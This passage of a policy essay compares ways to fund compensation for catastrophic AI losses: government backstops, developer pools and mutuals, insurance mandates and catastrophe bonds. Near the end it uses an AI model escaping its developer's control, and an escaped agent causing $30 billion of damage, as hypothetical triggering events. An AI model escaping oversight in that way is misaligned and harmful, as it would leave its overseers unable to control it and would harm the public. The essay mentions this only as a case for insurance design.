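Insurance today would pay 1% of the $30 billion loss. Under the layered scheme, insurers and the industry would pay 68% of it before any public money was needed. They would pay only about 2% of the $1 trillion loss, so at that size the scheme would be mostly government-funded.

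The government could probably raise the money, since Congress approved more than $4 trillion of relief during the Covid-19 pandemic. But it might not promise so much in advance. If Congress capped the public layer at $100 billion, using TRIA's figure, victims of the $1 trillion disaster would still be $879.5 billion short.

Both examples also depend on the victims having valid legal claims. A backstop for liability insurance would not help a shop that lost a week's sales in an outage if the law gave the shop no right to sue. To help such businesses, legislators would have to give them that right or pay them directly.

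### Who should bear the last $9.5 billion

In the $30 billion example, the government layer might cover losses that the company responsible could pay for itself. Anthropic had about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. If it caused the disaster and the government paid $9.5 billion without asking for the money back, taxpayers would be protecting Anthropic's shareholders as well as the victims.

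Bessent has told Congress not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability" and says they are asking for an exemption, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. FedScoop also reports that OpenAI previously backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI. A nuclear-style cap on liability would conflict with Bessent's position, but a government backstop does not need a cap. The government could pay victims promptly and then recover what it could from the developer, much as Japan is recovering money from Tepco. Taxpayers would then bear only what the company could not repay.

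A developer might also take less care if other people paid for its disasters. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $30 billion loss, and could afford the whole $29.7 billion its present insurance would leave unpaid, halving that chance would save it about $15 million a year on average. In the layered scheme, if five developers shared the pool equally and the government did not recover what it paid, the developer would bear $4 billion of the loss, and halving the chance would save it only $2 million a year.

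The rest of the benefit would go to the four rival developers ($8 million a year between them), the government ($4.75 million) and the insurers ($250,000). Society would gain as much from the precaution as before, but the company able to take it would have much less reason to do so. The pool could restore the incentive by charging dangerous developers more, if it could identify them.

How the pool is funded therefore matters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that public compensation funds, such as America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, create the worst incentives. That fund's main income is a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

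Trout and colleagues make a good case that promising no help would not avoid moral hazard, because governments usually help after a disaster anyway, and companies know it. A formal backstop would let the government set conditions beforehand, such as security requirements, disclosure and contributions from developers. The American government has made a modest profit from the fees in the Price-Anderson scheme. A backstop without such conditions would be harder to defend, because it would make a rescue more certain while the government got nothing in return.

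### Whether a few developers could fund a pool

Five developers would owe $4 billion each to fill a $20 billion pool. If the disaster bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would owe $5 billion each. The nuclear scheme already exposes companies to similar sums. An operator with 20 reactors could owe nearly $3.2 billion after another company's accident, though it could pay in instalments over more than six years.

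Instalments make the scheme easier for operators to afford, but the money arrives more slowly. If operators paid the yearly maximum for all 95 reactors, the nuclear pool would collect less than $2.4 billion a year. Injured people cannot wait six years for treatment, so somebody would have to lend against the later payments.

AI developers might also find it hard to pay when the pool needed the money, because one AI disaster could reduce all their revenues at once. Governments might restrict every developer's best models, or frightened customers might stop using them. A reactor owner, by contrast, can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at somebody else's plant.

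Collecting the money beforehand would reduce this problem. To build up $20 billion in ten years, five developers would each have to contribute $400 million a year, ignoring investment returns. For Anthropic, that would be about 0.6% of its annualised revenue in July 2026. The pool would be only half full after five years, and one large accident could empty it just as insurers were withdrawing other cover. A domestic pool would also find it hard to collect from a foreign company that had released its model for anyone to download.

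Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes that frontier developers cover whatever the responsible company cannot pay. This would cover much larger losses than a $20 billion pool, but it could bankrupt all the developers. Their shared exposure could lead them to insure one another voluntarily (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Many of America's largest law firms already belong to mutual insurers, even though they compete for clients.

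### A mutual for frontier developers

A mutual could employ people who understand the risk as well as collect money. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani and two AIUC colleagues propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Each developer would have a financial reason to investigate its rivals, because it would help pay for their disasters.

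The usual precedent for mutual AI insurance is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American electricity companies created after Three Mile Island. Trout and colleagues say it has played an important part in the industry's self-regulation. But it covers its members' own losses, such as damaged reactors and the cost of long shutdowns, while the public's claims fall under the Price-Anderson Act. It is therefore better evidence that competitors can police one another than that they can compensate the public.

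Shipping has a closer equivalent to a frontier AI mutual. Most of the world's merchant fleet, by tonnage, insures its liability for collisions, injuries and oil spills through mutuals called protection and indemnity clubs, and the main clubs share their largest claims. But they can spread those claims across thousands of shipowners, while a frontier AI mutual might have five members.

A mutual could also protect its members from higher standards. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that a single insurer covering the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. It might help the weakest developer catch up with common practice but avoid research showing that common practice was inadequate. Strict liability would remove this incentive, because the mutual would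 pay whether or not its member had followed industry practice.

Sharing information about security failures, including under Friedman's plan, might raise antitrust problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, while FedScoop reports that Bessent spoke against a liability waiver for the companies. The two waivers are separate, so legislators could let developers exchange safety information without reducing what they owe to victims.

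### Making developers buy cover

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. According to CSIS, he hopes insurers' scrutiny would push developers to invest in safety. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that motor insurers have good reason to fund honest crash tests because they pay for crashes, whereas a verifier chosen by an AI developer loses nothing when a model it approved causes harm.

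Motor insurance also shows that the law can require too little cover. Massachusetts made motor insurance compulsory in 1927 and nearly every other state followed, but many states still require only about $25,000 of cover for each person injured, and a serious injury can cost many times that. A legislature that made AI insurance compulsory could likewise set a limit too low to matter in a catastrophe.

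*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares two possible insurance mandates. The broad one would require many developers and deployers to each buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Trout expects this to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

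He prefers a narrow mandate for the few companies at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers could not exclude those events. A developer could not use its own captive insurer to meet the requirement, and the insurer it used would need a high financial strength rating.

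Ordinary insurers might not sell such a policy. After talking to insurers, Trout concludes that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit, or $18–30 million for a $300 million limit. Cyber insurance usually costs 0.05–0.5%. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not.

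Insurers that cover a risk jointly can still monitor safety carefully. American Nuclear Insurers, through which insurers share the liability risk of reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium based on what it finds. However, its inspectors can apply established engineering methods, whereas AI specialists still disagree about how to make a frontier model safe.

Trout argues that even a crude premium could help. If the premium rose with the scale of a developer's operations, the developer would have a reason to expand more slowly, although better safeguards would not lower its premium. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about pricing, but it gives insurers a much smaller role than the nuclear comparison suggests.

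The cover is also small compared with the losses, since a $2 billion policy would pay less than 7% of the $30 billion loss and 0.2% of the $1 trillion one. If a developer had a 0.1% yearly chance of using up the policy, halving that chance would save the insurer an average of $1 million a year. A mutual with five such members would save $5 million a year, which could justify a small team of inspectors but probably not the large research programme its supporters have in mind.

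### Borrowing from investors with catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. In a simple version, investors put $500 million into a trust for three years, and a developer pays them for taking the risk. The investors get their money back unless a specified disaster happens, in which case the trust pays the $500 million towards the developer's liabilities. Because the trust already holds the money, victims do not depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent.

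AI Frontiers argues that such bonds could also press developers to adopt tougher safety standards, because investors would demand a higher return if they thought a developer was becoming more dangerous. Outsiders could then use the price to estimate roughly how risky investors considered the developer.

Trout and colleagues are more cautious about catastrophe bonds, because investors would know far less than the developer about its models. Someone would still have to do an expensive risk assessment before the bonds' price was a useful measure of the risk. Funding the cover in full is also expensive. If investors wanted 8% a year above the interest on safe assets, covering the $9.5 billion government layer would cost $760 million a year. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

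The bond also needs a trigger that both sides can check. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used catastrophe bonds to insure against earthquakes, whose strength and location scientists can measure within hours. But investors and victims might argue for years over whether an AI model had caused an outage.

### Reactors, software and what would count as an AI disaster

The same difficulty affects a government backstop. CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors, all at known sites and under one federal regulator. A reactor accident happens in one place, but a faulty AI model could harm people through thousands of businesses in different places and under different regulators, and each business might have modified the model differently.

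The comparison with reactors is stronger for raising money than for paying claims. A few companies build the frontier models, so a government could identify them and collect from them. But an administrator paying claims would have to decide which of thousands of losses came from the model and which came from the way a business had used it. The nuclear rule that one fund covers everyone who might be liable could help. Patients harmed by a pharmacy's AI system could claim on the fund first, and the developer, vendor and pharmacy could argue about their shares later.

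CSIS wants Congress to define the covered event in advance by naming the kind of model failure, the amount of loss and the official who would certify it. CSIS warns that a vague definition could delay payment for years, as the war exclusion did in Merck's NotPetya claim.

One possible definition comes from a bill that Anthropic has drafted for Congress. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the bill would let the government halt a model that poses an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control or a cyberattack.

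Anthropic wrote those thresholds for stopping models, not for compensating victims. If a backstop used the same thresholds, $30 billion of damage by an escaped agent would qualify. A faulty update that led thousands of pharmacies to approve dangerous prescriptions would not, even if the prescriptions killed far more than 50 people, because nobody had attacked anything and the model had not escaped. A definition based only on the size of the loss would include both, but officials would still have to decide which injuries the model had caused.

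Pool Re shows how a narrow definition can exclude losses that its designers did not expect. After the London Bridge attack in 2017, the police closed Borough Market and traders lost income, but Pool Re could not cover them because their premises were undamaged. Parliament changed the law two years later. An AI scheme would probably need similar corrections, and the victims of the first unexpected event could go uncompensated.

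CSIS would delay the backstop until an incident database and other groundwork were in place, so that Congress had evidence for setting its terms. It says that if private insurance develops well, the backstop would never be triggered and would cost nothing. That ignores moral hazard, since a guarantee can make developers less careful even when it pays nothing. Delay is also risky, because a disaster might happen before the backstop exists, and Congress would then have to improvise as Japan did.

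Some preparation could start without agreement on a government backstop. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could add up what their policies would pay if an AI agent shut down a regional power grid, although the exercise would not produce reliable probabilities. The difference between that total and the damage would give Congress a first estimate of how large the backstop would have to be.
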